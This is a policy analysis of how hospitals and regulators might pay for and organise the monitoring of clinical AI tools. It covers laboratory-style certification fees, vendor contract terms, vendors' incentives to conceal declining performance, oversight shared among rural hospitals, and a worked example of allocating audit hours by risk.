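Federal law requires the certification programme for clinical laboratories to pay for itself through fees on the laboratories. The fees rise with the number of tests a laboratory performs (Wyoming Department of Health, *CLIA Certificate Fee Schedule*, 2024). Laboratories use tests rather than develop them, so the closest equivalent for AI would be a fee on hospitals that use it.

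Over two years, a laboratory with few specialties that runs 5,000 tests a year would pay $1,700 for its certificate and one inspection, or 17 cents a test. A laboratory that runs 1.2 million tests a year would pay $17,260, or 0.7 cents a test. Even a fee that rises with size can therefore cost small organisations much more per unit of work.

CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Fees* (2023) explains that a 20% fee increase in 2018 wasn't enough to keep the programme going beyond the 2023 fiscal year. CMS then added another 18%, plus about 5% for inflation, and plans to adjust the fees for inflation every two years. Without such adjustments, a fixed dollar fee pays for less checking each year.

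The programme also has an inexpensive way to check the private accreditors that some laboratories use instead of government inspectors. Each year, the government reinspects 5% of the laboratories they accredit. To fund this, every accredited laboratory pays 5% of what a full inspection would cost, so one that would otherwise pay $1,477 pays $74.

A regulator could charge AI developers a fee for each tool and use the money to audit some of the tools. A $500 fee on each of 1,000 tools would cover 50 audits at $10,000 each. Developers would not know in advance which tools the regulator would choose, so all of them would have some reason to prepare.

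Hospitals would probably still bear much of the cost through higher prices. But a shared audit could be much cheaper than separate ones. If 200 hospitals use a tool, a $10,000 audit costs $50 per hospital. Each hospital would still need to test the tool on its own patients.

### Writing monitoring into the vendor's contract

A hospital can require the vendor to report a tool's performance every quarter, give notice of updates, repair faults within a set time and let an outsider audit the results. The vendor will normally add the cost of this work to the price. A large health system may be able to get better terms without paying more, but a small hospital has less bargaining power.

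Rural hospitals may have more influence with vendors than usual now. Laura Kreofsky of Microsoft told the American Hospital Association discussion, which Microsoft sponsored, that federal money for rural health had made "every vendor interested in rural markets". She advised hospitals to insist on models built for rural communities. It would be sensible for hospitals to demand contract terms on monitoring too.

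Governments can save public agencies some of the legal work by supplying model contract clauses for AI. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency puts such clauses in the online marketplace where agencies buy technology. The Open Contracting Partnership praises this approach but reports that agencies often bring in their procurement and technical teams too late. Agencies also need someone to read the vendors' reports, or even good clauses will achieve little.

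Hospitals and vendors disagree about how much of this work vendors should have to do. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It wants standards that specify what vendors measure, which results trigger further evaluation, and what vendors must tell users. The American College of Surgeons also wants vendors to do the monitoring, according to MedTech Dive. Both groups represent members who would have less work under these proposals.

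AdvaMed argues that existing quality rules provide strong ways to monitor devices, and it opposes new duties that duplicate them. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggests that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after launch. The University of Pennsylvania's cancer model is a good reason to doubt this, because a drop in laboratory testing could weaken a locked model too.

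The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) takes a middle position by leaving each hospital and vendor to agree on who monitors what. This favors hospitals with good lawyers and data staff.

The American Hospital Association also wants the FDA's monitoring standards to exclude administrative tools and clinical decision support tools that don't count as medical devices. Hospitals themselves would then have to negotiate vendors' duties for those tools.

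### When the vendor checks its own product

A vendor has advantages as a monitor because it knows the tool, can repair it and may see results from many hospitals. But it loses money if it reports that the tool has got worse.

Suppose 100 hospitals each pay a vendor $50,000 a year, and ten would cancel if the vendor admitted a serious decline. The vendor would lose $500,000 a year by admitting it. If the vendor hides the decline and has a 10% chance of being caught and paying $2 million in damages, its expected cost is $200,000. A vendor that cares only about money will keep quiet unless the chance of discovery alone rises above 25% or the damages alone rise above $5 million.

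A vendor can mislead a hospital without lying by choosing an easy set of patients, reporting overall accuracy when sensitivity has fallen, or setting the threshold for a warning too low. A contract should let the hospital choose the measure and the sample, and give it the raw outputs so that somebody else can repeat the calculation. Hospitals could also choose an outside auditor together and have the vendor pay, since an auditor chosen by the vendor has a reason to keep the vendor happy.

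The vendor's system may already hold some useful monitoring data. Grigg wants to know how much doctors edit the notes that AI scribes draft, because a doctor who signs every note unchanged may not be reading them closely. A contract could require the vendor to supply those figures each month. They would help identify which doctors' notes to check at very little cost, though they wouldn't measure the notes' accuracy.

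### Sharing the work between hospitals

Small hospitals have the most to gain from sharing oversight. HIT Consultant reports that 54% of leaders at small hospitals in Black Book's survey had low confidence that they could produce a complete audit trail. Much of the work is also the same everywhere, so ten hospitals that use the same tool don't each need to learn how it works and write a new test.

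The small hospital in the earlier example has five tools and a minimum oversight cost of $150,000. If 60% of that cost is for work that is the same at every hospital, ten hospitals could split that work equally and pay $9,000 each. The other 40% is for work that requires local data and staff, so each hospital would still pay $60,000 for it. The minimum would fall to $69,000, less than half of what the hospital would pay alone.

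Some hospitals already share oversight through Community Connect, a scheme in which a smaller hospital gets its health records system from a larger one. Amy McDaniel, who runs Iowa Specialty Hospital, said in the American Hospital Association discussion that her hospital benefits from the University of Iowa's oversight and vendor evaluation. The larger system can benefit too, because the supplier, Epic, often pilots new features at her hospital before the larger system adopts them.

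The smaller hospital gives up some control in return. Grande Ronde also gets its records system from a larger institution. Grigg said tools sometimes arrive without any process for his hospital to comment on them, and that it needs the larger institution's approval for some tools it wants. A shared service could fail in the same way if the host checks the tools it cares about most and leaves the smaller hospital to assume its own tools are safe.

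The host's tests may also not apply to rural patients. NRHA (2025), the US rural health association, notes that rural patients are often older and have more complex medical needs, and that many AI tools suit urban ways of working. A shared team should therefore do the common work once but run the final test at each hospital, or at least at each type of hospital.

Most of the other current schemes share guidance rather than staff. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) offers free frameworks and tools to health organisations of any size. HIT Consultant reports that an IT director at South Carolina's association of primary care centres praised CHAI's playbooks for taking account of shared services and limited capacity. The Kansas Hospital Association (2026) offers hospitals a policy template and a guide to implementing it. These materials can save a small hospital weeks of writing,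 but someone still has to test the AI tools.

The American Hospital Association wants federal agencies to help with training, technical assistance and possibly grants. A grant for an analyst shared among hospitals would probably do more for monitoring than another template, as long as the hospitals agreed on who would pay the analyst when the grant ended.

The best evidence for sharing is indirect. In the 2024 national survey, hospitals in multi-hospital systems reported a higher rate of checking. But a contract between separate hospitals may work less well than a head office that can give orders.

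### Dividing 1,000 hours among 12 tools

A hospital has to decide which tools get the most attention, regardless of how it pays for oversight. If it has 1,000 staff hours a year for 12 tools, an equal split gives each tool about 83 hours, enough for one repeat audit and little else.

| Rated risk | Tools | Hours each | Total hours | What the hours could buy for each tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 200 | 600 | A first audit and a targeted chart review |
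| Medium | 4 | 75 | 300 | One repeat audit |
| Low | 5 | 20 | 100 | Less than two hours of monitoring a month |

To split the hours by risk, the hospital needs to know how many people each tool affects, how often it is wrong, how much harm an error does, and whether staff usually catch the error before it does harm. It also needs to estimate how much an extra hour of checking would find. A very dangerous tool may not need more hours if staff already catch nearly all its errors.

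An example shows how much the ratings matter. Suppose every tool has a 10% chance of developing a serious fault in a year. An undetected fault does $1 million of harm in a high-risk tool, $200,000 in a medium-risk one and $20,000 in a low-risk one. Staff who spend h hours on a tool have an h/(h + 50) chance of finding a fault in time to prevent the harm. The last column below assumes that the hospital mistakenly swapped the ratings of one high-risk tool and one low-risk tool.

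| Expected harm prevented | Equal split | Split by risk, correct ratings | Split by risk, two ratings swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk tools | $187,500 | $240,000 | $188,600 |
| Medium-risk tools | $50,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Low-risk tools | $6,300 | $2,900 | $3,900 |
| Total | $243,800 | $290,900 | $240,500 |

If the ratings are correct, splitting the budget by risk prevents 19% more harm for the same money. A single swap in the ratings removes the whole advantage, because the dangerous tool then gets 20 hours instead of 200, and the chance of catching a fault in it falls from 80% to 29%.

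Such mistakes are plausible. A scheduling tool may look harmless but could delay appointments for seriously ill patients. A tool's sponsor also has a reason to call it low-risk. A hospital could use 50 of the 1,000 hours to examine a few low-rated tools at random, much as the government reinspects some accredited laboratories, and change the ratings if the results are surprising.

Ratings also don't help if too many tools are rated high-risk. Schneck Medical Center classes any tool that directly affects patient care as high-risk. If eight of the 12 tools met that test, giving each 200 hours would take 1,600 hours. The hospital would then have to rank the high-risk tools against each other.

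### What gives way, and whose diagnosis fits

Each of these arrangements takes money, time or control from something else, and each makes the most sense if a particular view of the problem is right.

| Arrangement | What gives way | The position it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced share | New tools | Oversight gets too little because managers undervalue it |
| Conditional release | Speed of deployment | Payment rules decide which checks staff do |
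| Fees on developers | Developers' profits, or hospitals' money through higher prices | Oversight gets too little because developers don't bear all the harm |
| Monitoring in contracts | A lower price or other contract terms | Payment rules and contracts decide who does the work |
| Shared services | Local control and some of the host's staff time | Oversight gets too little at small organisations because of fixed costs |
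| Split by risk | Checks on tools with low ratings | The total may be enough, but the hospital spends it on the wrong checks |

Changes to Medicare payment would also fit the view that payment rules matter most. Statutory audits are based on the assumption that organisations would otherwise do too little.

A hospital that doesn't know which position is right can still try some of these arrangements cheaply. It can change its split of hours next year if the ratings prove wrong, and it can test conditional release on one purchase. A large ring-fence, or a fee that hospitals end up paying through higher prices, is harder to justify without better evidence of what the extra checks would prevent.
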